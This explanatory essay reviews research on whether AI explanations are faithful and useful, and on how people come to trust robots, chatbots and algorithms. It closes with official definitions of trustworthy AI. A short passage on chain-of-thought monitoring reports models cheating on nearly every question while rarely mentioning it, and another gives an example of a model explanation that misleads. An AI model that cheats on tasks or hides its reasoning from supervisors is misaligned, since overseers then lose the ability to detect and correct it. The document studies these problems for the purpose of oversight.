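Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer stronger evidence that models' explanations are useful. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For instance, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement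 that the explanation delivered:

*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If the observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gained 9 points out of a possible 30, and the score would be 30%. All 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11% and about 37%. Their explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider can't supply.

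About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observing models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

An explanation can help people predict a model without giving the model's real reasons. In the bank example, the network approved 760 of the 790 applicants who had missed no payments, so someone who believed the false explanation would predict most of these decisions correctly. Mayne and colleagues take their comparison cases from real data, which makes the cases realistic but also preserves correlations like this one. To find out whether the postcode was responsible, a bank would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

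Reasoning can also help people monitor a model even if it isn't completely faithful. If an agent's chain-of-thought contains a plan to cheat, its supervisors have a good reason to stop the agent, but they learn much less if no plan appears, since Anthropic's models cheated on nearly every question and rarely mentioned it. Supervisors may learn more on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model relies on its written steps by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the model carries it forward.

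Barez and colleagues discuss a medical case in which an unfaithful explanation could still help. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying one from a similar patient in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can compare the textbook reasons with the patient's symptoms and test results, and those reasons may support the diagnosis even though the model never used them. But they may also hide a systematic error, for instance if the model copies the wrong diagnosis whenever a rare disease resembles a common one. A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position than the doctor, because checking their own payment record won't reveal whether the bank's network used their postcode.

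## What did Glikson and Woolley find about trust in AI?

Most people never find out whether a system's explanations are faithful, and they decide whether to trust it on other grounds, such as whether it has been right before, what job it is doing, or how pleasant its voice is. In *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ella Glikson of Bar-Ilan University and Anita Williams Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed research on how such factors affect trust. They wrote for management scholars and started from the premise that AI will succeed at work only if workers trust it. They found that transparency usually helps to build trust, but that it is one of several factors, some of which are unrelated to how a system reaches its outputs.

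### How they gathered and sorted the studies

Glikson and Woolley searched Google Scholar and then three databases that cover business, engineering and psychology, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a later review. They collected about 250 articles from 1999 to 2019, about 150 of them empirical. They compared and grouped the findings rather than pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis, so readers can learn which way a factor usually moves trust, but not by how much.

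The review sorts AI into three forms. A robot has a body. A virtual agent has no body but has an identity, such as a face on a screen or a name in a chat window. Embedded AI has neither. It works out of sight inside something else, such as a search engine, and people may not know it is there. An airport, for example, could use the same route-finding program in a robot that leads travellers to the gate, behind a named character on a screen, or inside a map app.

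The framework also includes machine intelligence, meaning the system's capabilities. Glikson and Woolley name this and the form the AI takes as important influences on how trust develops. Capabilities may also matter in combination with other factors. For instance, a friendly face may help an airport robot that can answer questions, but on a robot that can say only three sentences, it may raise expectations the robot can't meet. People's impression of a machine can also be quite different from what it can do. In many robot experiments, a hidden researcher controls the robot, so participants who find it clever are judging a person.

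Finally, the review separates cognitive trust, which comes from judging that a system is competent and reliable, from emotional trust, which comes from feelings towards it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which applies the review's framework to AI assistants, takes this distinction from Daniel McAllister's 1995 study of trust between people. The 2024 report describes emotional trust as depending on things like the ties that make someone feel comfortable relying on another person. One driver may trust a navigation system because it has been right all year, and another because they have grown fond of its voice. If the maps go out of date, the first driver's trust should fall with the first few wrong turns, but the second driver's may last longer because it never depended on the directions.

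| Factor | What it means | Trust it mainly affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tangibility | People can see or touch the AI | Cognitive |
| Transparency | People have information about how it works or how well | Cognitive |
| Reliability | It performs consistently and makes few errors | Cognitive |
| Task characteristics | The job is technical or calls for social skill | Cognitive |
| Immediacy behaviours | It acts in ways that make it seem attentive and close | Cognitive |
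| Anthropomorphism | It looks, sounds or seems human | Emotional |

### Presence, manner and task

For tangibility, Glikson and Woolley could draw on *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experimental works. People found robots more persuasive, and thought better of them, when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. Sharing a space with the robot seemed to matter more than the robot having a body, because people responded in much the same way to a video of a robot as to an animated character. The survey tallied the direction of the effects but didn't measure their size.

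Immediacy behaviours are small social signals such as leaning in, responding promptly or speaking up unprompted. David DeSteno and colleagues (2012) tested the opposite kind of signal by having a robot called Nexi touch its face, touch its hands, cross its arms and lean away while it talked to people. The team had already linked these four gestures to selfish behaviour between humans. Participants who saw them read intentions into Nexi that it did not have, trusted it less and acted on that distrust in an economic game.

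Speech can have a similar effect, as Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues found in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022). Students in a university library followed a robot and dropped off the packages it carried. For some, the robot only made sounds, and for others it also spoke, for instance to announce a delivery and suggest moving on. On a five-point scale, average agreement that the robot wanted the person's best interest was 3.41 with sounds alone and 4.25 with speech. Average agreement with "I trust the robot" was 4.00 with sounds alone and 4.38 with speech, but with only 25 questionnaires that difference could easily be due to chance.

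The talking robot may also have distracted people. At the last stop, the robot halted beside an emergency exit. Six of the 14 individuals and groups that heard only sounds noticed the exit, compared with none of the six that heard speech. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen, so this is only weak evidence. Designers would have a problem if the features that make a robot seem well-meaning also stop people from looking around.

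In the best-known experiment on anthropomorphism, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest rode in the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. The last group trusted their car the most to drive competently. Both self-driving cars had the same abilities, so the extra trust in the one with a name was not evidence that it was safer.

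People also trust AI more with some jobs than others. Min Kyung Lee (2018) described four management decisions to participants and told them that either a person or an algorithm had made each one. Participants thought the algorithm was as fair and trustworthy as the human manager at assigning and scheduling work, which seemed mechanical. They trusted it less with hiring and evaluating staff, which seemed to need human skill. Participants had no record of how well either decision-maker performed, so their answers show what people expect AI to be good at. Those expectations may be out of date by the time a company acts on them.

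### What transparency did to trust

Glikson and Woolley group studies of several kinds of information under transparency. Explaining how an algorithm worked or disclosing how reliable it was mostly raised trust, while warning people that the system was uncertain lowered it. Explanations sometimes lowered trust too, as in René Kizilcec's experiment on students' grades, where too much information about the grading eroded it.

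An earlier experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) shows why an increase in trust can be hard to interpret. Students judged whether slides of countryside showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. At first they expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was good, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance whether or not they were warranted, so it could encourage people to use a good aid they would otherwise have ignored or to follow a poor one.

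Disclosing reliability can help people tell these cases apart. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated system that helps soldiers avoid firing on their own side. The system looks for a signal from a friendly transponder and reports "unknown" if it finds none. An unknown target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, so a soldier needs to know how reliable that response is. The researchers told half of the 24 participants how reliable the aid was, and those participants matched their reliance on it more closely to its actual reliability than the others did.

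A reliability figure gives people a reason to accept a system's output without explaining how the system works, which is close to what Pieters calls an explanation-for-confidence. A soldier with two seconds to decide may find the figure more useful than an explanation of the mechanism.

Warnings of uncertainty can be the most useful information of all, even when they lower trust. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator with a car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car was handling the conditions. These drivers trusted the car less than the other group did, but they took over the controls faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the display to alert them. That would be dangerous if the display were unreliable.

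A manager who read only that explanations raise trust and warnings lower it might keep the explanations and drop the warnings, which would have been the wrong choice in the snow.

### How trust changes with use

Glikson and Woolley found that how trust changes over time tends to depend on the form of AI. Trust in robots usually starts low and rises as people work with them, while trust in virtual agents and embedded AI usually starts high and falls. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that the pattern for robots resembles the way trust often grows between people.

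Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) provide some of the best evidence for a high starting point. In one of their experiments, people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, though it was the same advice. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

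*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from people. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and was then advised 170 would move to 159 pounds if the advice came from an algorithm and 156 if it came from people.

Logg and her colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. In five studies by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. People seem less forgiving of a computer's errors than of a person's, perhaps because they expect the computer to be close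 to perfect.

The two results are reasonably consistent if trust starts high and falls at the first visible error, although they seem contradictory and writers often cite them on opposite sides of the argument over whether people like algorithms. But the studies were single sessions with different people, so neither shows anyone's trust falling over months of use.

Studies outside the laboratory sometimes find the opposite. In a survey by Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns (2017), Tesla owners recalled trusting the car's Autopilot only moderately at first and said their trust had grown with use. Autopilot is embedded AI, so according to the general pattern their trust should have started high and fallen. One weakness of the survey is that drivers who lost faith in the system may have sold the car or lost interest in answering questions about it. Those who did answer may also have misremembered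 how much they trusted it at first.

Workers may also distrust embedded AI from the start. Angèle Christin (2017) found that journalists resisted web analytics, and legal professionals resisted risk scores, by foot-dragging, gaming the numbers and openly criticising the tools. In *Why do users trust algorithms?*, Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues (2022) also start from the premise that a general distrust of algorithms persists in organisations.

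The difference probably depends largely on who the participants are and what they can lose. A judge has a professional reputation and a defendant to think about, while someone guessing weights in an online experiment has no expertise to defend and won't lose their job over a bad guess. The security analysts in Ehsan's firewall case were in a position similar to the judge's, and they ignored an accurate system because they would take the blame for its errors. Logg and her colleagues also found that experienced forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made the experts' estimates worse. Companies that rely on laboratory results to predict how their staff will respond to a new system may overestimate how readily they will accept it.

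Trust in robots doesn't rise by itself either. Washburn and colleagues describe three armed, remotely operated robots that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. In earlier tests, faults such as a loose wire and an overheated motor had made the robots move unexpectedly. Engineers improved the design before deployment, but the robots' reputation led soldiers to refuse to take them on patrol, so hands-on experience had no chance to build trust.

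### Following a robot that people rate badly

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found that people trusted a robot less when it made mistakes but still followed its instructions, although one would expect unreliability to reduce both trust and compliance.

They invited 40 people, one at a time, to what was supposedly a friend's house for lunch. The friend was out, and a robot received them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it went in the wrong direction and carried out the wrong selection from a menu. It then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what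 it asked.

Glikson and Woolley report that 91% of people followed all of the robot's instructions, but Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 people poured the juice. If so, at most 67.5% of the whole group can have followed every instruction. Applying the 91% only to people who met the faulty robot doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If there were 20 people in each group, about 18 of the 27 who poured would have met the faulty robot and nine the working one, so compliance would not have been similar. The 91% may be an average over the four requests. It is safer to cite the study for its main finding than for that number.

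Even the main finding is uncertain, because 40 people are too few to rule out a fairly large difference. For example, with two groups of 20, suppose 16 people had poured the juice for the working robot and 11 for the faulty one. Those rates would be 80% and 55%, but a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) would find no significant difference. The robot's faults may therefore have discouraged some people without the study detecting it.

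Participants did give the requests some thought. Whether they could undo the result significantly affected their willingness to comply. They could retrieve letters from a bin, for example, but not juice from a plant pot. This fits Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, in which people weigh their trust against the risk they see in each situation.

The participants' own reasons raise a more basic doubt about how much the experiment shows about trust in robots. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues reported in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015) that 26 of the 40 gave answers that amounted to being on "autopilot", such as saying they had simply followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have had this in mind, since nobody asked them directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they may have been trusting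 the university not to let them destroy anyone's post.

An experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) made the situation look more dangerous. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) relays a description of it. The researchers asked 42 volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. On the way, it led some of them into the wrong room and went round in circles. Smoke later filled the corridor and an alarm went off. In the main part of the experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot's directions to an unfamiliar exit, including those who had watched it get lost minutes earlier.

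Schneier's title describes people following the robot as trust, and Robinette's team also called it overtrust. Washburn and colleagues suggest two other explanations, neither of which requires that people trusted the robot. Only about a third of the participants noticed the doorway they had come in by, so many of the rest may have thought the robot was pointing to the only way out. People who have agreed to a small request, such as joining a study, also become more likely to agree to a bigger one.

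People may even follow a machine while arguing with it. In an obedience experiment by Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013), a small humanoid robot told people to keep renaming computer files long after they wanted to stop. In *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), the researchers report that participants knew they could leave at any time, and that many mentioned this to the robot but carried on. About 46% continued to the end, compared with 86% of those who took orders from a human. Their obedience to the robot is reliance only in a very thin sense, and hardly a sign of trust.

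Washburn and colleagues' library robot met more resistance. In one version of the route, it stopped at a door with a sign saying that opening it would set off an alarm. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited for a minute. When it nudged the door, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down. But unlike Salem's robot, it never explicitly asked for what it wanted done. The result shows that people won't act on a drastic instruction they have to guess at, but it is still unknown whether they would have refused a spoken one.

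### How far the evidence goes

Glikson and Woolley acknowledge that too many of the studies they reviewed were short experiments with small samples. They expect trust to develop differently over longer periods and when more is at stake. One study had only 12 participants. If nine of 12 people follow a system, the rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so it's possible that most people would follow the system or that most would ignore it.

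Researchers can't easily fix the lack of risk. Salem and colleagues point out that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that might hurt someone. Participants also tend to feel safe in an approved university study, whatever the robot does. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, people who don't feel vulnerable aren't showing trust. Longer studies in homes and workplaces would help, because people there have their own money, health and jobs at stake.

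The studies also measured trust in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Dzindolet's team asked people how trustworthy an aid was, Logg's measured how far people's guesses moved, and Salem's recorded whether people threw away the post. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* found that experiments often don't include a definition of trust in their design. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a more recent critical review, singles out the variety of measures and the lack of long, high-stakes studies as the main cautions. Both still apply to much newer work.

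Most of the original researchers had not set out to measure cognitive or emotional trust specifically, so Glikson and Woolley inferred the type from the questions or behaviour in each study. These inferences can be uncertain. For example, the review links anthropomorphism specifically with emotional trust, but the talking car in the simulator raised people's expectation that it would drive competently, which is cognitive trust by the review's own definition. Perhaps people liked the voice and therefore concluded that the car must be good at driving, so a questionnaire about competence picked up the effect of an emotional response. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) has since introduced a scale that measures the two kinds separately. Until studies use something like it, the table of factors is better read as a set of hypotheses about which kind of trust each factor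 affects.

A voice, a physical presence and a robot's uncrossed arms can all raise trust in a system without making it work better. Of the six factors, only reliability is itself a reason to trust a system, and even then people respond to the errors they happen to see. A company could therefore use the review's findings to help sell a poor product. This is not a criticism of Glikson and Woolley, who set out to explain trust, but it is a reason not to cite their review as evidence that transparent or human-like AI is trustworthy.

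The review also covers experiments only up to 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The virtual agents in those experiments could do far less than a current chatbot, and some of the fall in trust may have been a fair response to how bad they were.

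## What do other reviews of trust in AI add?

Glikson and Woolley asked what raises or lowers trust in AI. Other reviews estimate how large those effects are, examine who bears the risk when a system fails, and check whether experiments on trust measure trust at all. This last issue matters for the claim that explanation produces trust, because some questionnaires include understanding a system as part of trusting it.

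### From automation to AI

Research on trust in AI still relies on older work about automation. Benk and colleagues' *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* covers 1,156 studies published between 2000 and 2023. About a quarter of them cite Lee and See's 2004 review, the work they cite most often. Lee and See wrote mainly about workplaces such as cockpits, where misplaced trust can be catastrophic.

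Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled results from earlier studies. Of the 29 studies they found, only 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments. A robot's performance, such as how often it failed, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's trust in it. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 12%, so performance mattered but left most differences in trust unexplained. The correlation was 0.09 for characteristics of the person and 0.11 for the environment, and neither was clearly different from zero.

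In the experiments, the average effect was d = 0.71, so trust differed between the compared groups by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, about 76% of people in the more trusting group would be above the other group's average.

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a review of experiments on automation by Hoff and Bashir (2015), which divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from a person's character, situational trust from circumstances such as the difficulty and risk of the task, and learned trust from experience with the system. For example, a tourist who likes gadgets may trust a translation app from the start, but only for menus and not rental contracts. If the app then mistranslates a dish, the tourist's learned trust will fall, but their liking for gadgets may not change.

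*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) extended the statistical approach to 65 articles on AI, including chatbots and automated vehicles. It found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. This seems to contradict the earlier result about personal characteristics, but Hancock and colleagues had warned that their result rested on few studies and might change. Their review also covered only robots.

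The evidence on which personal characteristics matter is less clear. Everett, Claessens and colleagues report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that extraverted, open and agreeable people tend to trust AI more readily, but Zhou and colleagues (2020) found the highest trust among people low in openness. Results for gender are also inconsistent. Women trusted an autonomous police robot more than men did, but in a study of older adults, men were more accepting than women of robots that assist people at home.

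### Who is at risk

Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust as accepting vulnerability, much as Mayer and colleagues do. They exclude studies that treated emotion or attraction as trust, and criticise Glikson and Woolley for including some. One of their examples is a study that measured how attracted visitors were to a virtual museum guide. It is hard to learn what causes trust from a study that measured attraction instead.

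An anecdote in Hancock and colleagues' paper shows how easily trust and fondness get mixed up. A bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts, which Hancock and colleagues take as a sign that soldiers can easily come to trust robots. The soldiers may well have trusted it, but the medals are better evidence that they were fond of it.

Lockey and colleagues organise 102 articles around five challenges: explaining how AI works, making it accurate, automating human work, giving machines human features, and collecting large amounts of personal data. For each challenge, they list the risks to experts who work with AI, end users affected by its decisions, and society. If a hospital adopts a diagnostic program, its doctors may lose skills and face legal action over errors they can't explain. Patients may get the wrong treatment or lose control of their records.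 The risk to society is that the program may repeat the same bias across a whole population.

These groups can reasonably judge the same program differently, yet most studies ask only one of them. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, reports that participants used the system directly in nearly 94% of the experiments it reviewed. Such experiments leave out people such as patients, who don't use a diagnostic program themselves and may not know that their doctor does.

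People who can't inspect a system may instead judge those who oversee it. Lockey and colleagues cite a national survey in which the strongest predictor of trust in AI was the belief that regulation was adequate. This doesn't prove that better regulation would raise trust, since people who think well of institutions in general may give favourable answers to both questions.

### What the questionnaires ask

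Only 22 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues examined defined trust. Those 22 used 11 definitions, just three of which mentioned vulnerability. In 12 studies, participants had nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real stakes, such as money or an annoying wait after each mistake. Most used imaginary ones, such as game points or a simulated car crash, and it is uncertain whether these make people feel vulnerable. Participants in one staged emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. When people are not vulnerable, Vereschak and colleagues would speak of confidence instead of trust, a distinction close to the one Pieters draws.

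Researchers usually measure the attitude of trust with a questionnaire, but they don't agree on which one. Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different questionnaires in 32 papers that used one with several questions. More than half of the papers changed the original questions without checking that the new version still measured the same thing.

The most popular questionnaire, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, includes statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". They built it by asking university students how strongly various words related to trust, but did not validate it, as Benk and colleagues point out. Five of its statements are about distrust, which many researchers now consider a separate attitude rather than low trust. Someone may trust a navigation app to find the way but distrust its owner with their location data, and a single score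 would hide that difference.

Several scales treat understanding as a component of trust, which is the more serious problem for research on explainable AI. Everett and colleagues list one scale with the statement "I understand how the system is supposed to work" and another with "The inner workings of %system% are comprehensible", where the researcher fills in the system's name. A third scale has only four statements, and one is about understanding how and when to use the AI.

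Suppose people rate each of those four statements on a seven-point scale, and an explanation raises the one about understanding from 3 to 5 but leaves the others unchanged. The average rises by half a point, and the researchers could report that explanation increased trust, although nobody became more willing to depend on the system. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the statements about understanding separately.

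A single direct question has the opposite weakness, because it leaves each participant to decide what trust means. The most cited study in Benk and colleagues' collection, "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), did this. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing post-hoc explanations, but never defined trust. They asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or took participants' choice between models as a sign of trust, although a person can choose the better of two models without trusting either.

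### What behaviour can and can't reveal

Researchers can record what people do with a system's advice instead of asking them about their trust. Vereschak and colleagues found 25 papers that did this, and recommend calling the results "trust-related" measures, since people can rely on a system without trusting it. Even their survey defines reliance inconsistently, as following a recommendation in one passage and asking for one in another.

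Some experiments have participants decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This gives a switch ratio:

*switch ratio = times a person changed to the system's answer / times they first disagreed with it*

A person who disagreed with the system 20 times and switched to its answer in 12 of those cases has a ratio of 60%. The measure excludes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Its drawback is that the procedure is unusual outside a laboratory. In the seven papers with working prototypes, the recommendation appeared immediately.

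Neither kind of count shows whether people followed the right advice. Suppose a program tells cashiers whether banknotes are genuine or fake, and its answers are correct for 80 out of 100 notes. One cashier follows the 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another follows 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both followed the program 80% of the time, but the first judged all 100 notes correctly and the second only 60. Only four papers in the survey broke down their behavioural results in a way that could reveal this difference.

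Some researchers have looked for a sign of trust that participants can't control, such as heart rate or sweating. In the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, neither was related to trust.

### How two studies can disagree and both be right

Suppose two teams test the effect of warning cashiers that the banknote program makes mistakes. The first team asks cashiers to rate their trust in the program and finds that the warning lowers the average from 5.5 to 4.5 out of seven. The second records how often cashiers follow the program's advice and finds no change. Newspapers could report from the first study that warnings destroy trust, and from the second that they have no effect on it.

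Both results would make sense if the cashiers were beginners. They might expect the program to be right 90% of the time before the warning and 75% afterwards. Their opinion of it would have fallen, but they should still follow it if they expect to be right only 60% of the time on their own. An experienced cashier who expects to be right 80% of the time would follow the program before the warning and overrule it afterwards, so a third team that tested experienced cashiers could find a large drop in reliance. The three results are compatible because the first concerns an attitude, while the other two concern behaviour, which also depends on how accurate people expect to be without the program.

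Studies show the same split between reported trust and behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural experiment in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. People also rated Salem and colleagues' faulty robot badly but obeyed it anyway. In other cases, people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the stakes are high or new technology makes them anxious.

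People may also rely on AI because it serves their interests. In one die-rolling experiment that Everett and colleagues describe, people were more likely to behave dishonestly when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm. The opacity gave them deniability, so an explanation might have made the system less attractive to them. Researchers who measured only how often people used the algorithm would have counted this use as trust.

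### Where the reviews agree and conflict

| Review | Question | Method and size | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and See | How should designers encourage suitable reliance? | Narrative review | Trust should match what the system can do |
| Hancock and colleagues | What affects trust in robots? | Meta-analysis; 10 papers with correlations, 11 with experiments | Performance matters most |
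| Hoff and Bashir | What affects trust in automation? | Review of experiments | Trust has dispositional, situational and learned layers |
| Lockey and colleagues | What affects trust in AI, and who is at risk? | Review of 102 articles | Risks differ between experts, users and society |
| Vereschak and colleagues | How do experiments measure trust? | Review of 83 papers | Many omit a definition or real stakes |
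| Kaplan and colleagues | What predicts trust in AI? | Meta-analysis of 65 articles | The person, the AI and the context all matter |
| Benk and colleagues | How has the field developed? | Citation analysis of 1,156 articles, close reading of 128 | Much of the research lacks a theory of trust |
| Everett and colleagues | What principles explain the findings? | Narrative review | Trust varies by system, person and motive |

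The reviews agree that performance affects trust, though people respond to the performance they perceive. Lockey and colleagues describe a street game in which teams often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, even though the organisers had told them they needed it to progress. The reviews also agree that there is little evidence on how trust develops. Of the 128 heavily cited articles that Benk and colleagues read closely, 68.6% measured trust only once. More than a third of the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed lasted an hour or less.

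Some of the conflicts arise because the reviews define trust differently. Vereschak and colleagues don't accept a belief that a system is trustworthy as a measure of trust, because the belief alone puts nobody at risk. Everett and colleagues think it is difficult, and perhaps undesirable, to separate people's expectations of a system from their trust in it. Asking people only whether a system is reliable would therefore measure trust according to Everett and colleagues, but not according to Vereschak and colleagues. The stricter definition is more useful for testing explanations, since an explanation might convince someone that a system is reliable without making them willing to take a risk by relying on it.

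Other findings would conflict even if every study used the same definition. In most of the studies that Lockey and colleagues reviewed, human-like features increased trust, but one found that people trusted a very human-like care robot less than a more mechanical one. The systems in these studies differed, as did the jobs people wanted them to do.

Differences between systems also limit what we can conclude from surveys about "AI". Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but people trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI, which produces text or images. They also cite a review of more than 500 studies by Dang and Li (2025), which found average trust scores ranging from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Some of that gap may reflect how people in each country use rating scales.

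In the doctoral thesis *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) pooled 592 effects from 104 articles to test whether the links between trust and other factors depend on how researchers measured trust.

Two other large meta-analyses measure reactions to AI that are easily confused with trust. *From Tools to Agents* pools 287 effects on whether people accept AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effects from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to it. On average, consumers responded slightly worse to AI (d = −0.21). But the effect in a new study would be expected to fall anywhere from about −1.20 to 0.78, so consumers in that study could strongly dislike the AI or clearly prefer it. The meta-analysis attributes much of the apparent resistance to context and to how researchers study it.

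### Do the older findings apply to chatbots people use every day?

The factors found before 2020 still seem relevant to chatbots, but their relative importance may have changed. According to Everett and colleagues, Kaplan's team found that performance predicted trust in every type of AI the team compared, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for plain algorithms and automated vehicles. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which includes believing that a system is ethical and sincere. Sincerity matters more with a chatbot, which can state a falsehood in a friendly and confident way, than with a route planner, where it hardly arises.

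Culture may matter too. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of trust in chatbots, found that seeming human influenced trust more in Eastern cultures, while usefulness influenced it more in Western ones.

Researchers are adapting their measures of trust to generative AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started from 63 existing questions, including some about trust between people, and used interviews and focus groups to look for anything the questions missed. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) analyses Reddit discussions, while *What Users Think of Generative AI* draws on app reviews. These posts and reviews come from people using chatbots for their own purposes, which few laboratory studies can capture, but mildly satisfied users may never write one.

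There is much less support for applying Glikson and Woolley's trajectory, in which trust in virtual agents starts high and falls, to newer chatbots. Cabiddu and colleagues repeat the trajectory and explain that users expect high intelligence and are disappointed by the technology. If that is the cause, trust needn't fall when a chatbot meets or exceeds expectations. Everett and colleagues warn that findings about older systems may become outdated. But much of the research they cite measured people at a single point in time, so it can't show how trust in newer systems changes.

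In *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, Krueger, Riedl and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to work across disciplines on such problems. Their co-authors include Mayer and Hancock, whose earlier work on trust in organisations and in robots shaped the field.

Following chatbot users for a year would help, but the chatbot would probably change during that time. If their average trust rose from 4 to 5 out of seven, they might have learned how to use it well, or the company might have released a better model. Researchers could separate these explanations by also surveying new users at the start and end of the year. If new users averaged 4 at the start and 4.8 at the end, most of the increase probably came from the better model or its reputation, leaving about 0.2 points for personal experience. The researchers would also have to track down people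 who stopped using the chatbot, because average trust could rise just because those who lost trust in it had left.

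## What do governments and standards bodies mean by trustworthy AI?

Surveys can show whether people trust AI, but a government that buys or regulates it also has to decide when that trust is deserved. Official bodies have mostly set out lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. All the main lists include transparency and explanation among other requirements, so a system can provide good explanations and still fail to meet the rest. Most of the lists are voluntary. The EU has made some similar requirements binding, though it has postponed many of them until December 2027 or later.

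### The main definitions

The EU's definition comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The group revised a draft from December 2018 after receiving more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and published the final version in April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and its effects on society. The group gave guidance on ethics and robustness but not on the law.

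Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a summary of the document, lists four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group turned these into seven requirements:

- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own choices
- technology that is safe and hard to break
- privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
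- fairness, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

Explanation therefore appears twice, as the principle of explicability and as part of the transparency requirement. That requirement also covers telling people they are dealing with an AI, and traceability, which means keeping records of the data and decisions. The group accepted that nobody can fully explain some black boxes. For those it suggested other measures, such as audits, and said that the need for explanation depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be.

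The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One of the five principles covers transparency and explainability. It asks those who run AI systems to give people plain information about the factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". People harmed by the system should also get enough information to challenge the output.

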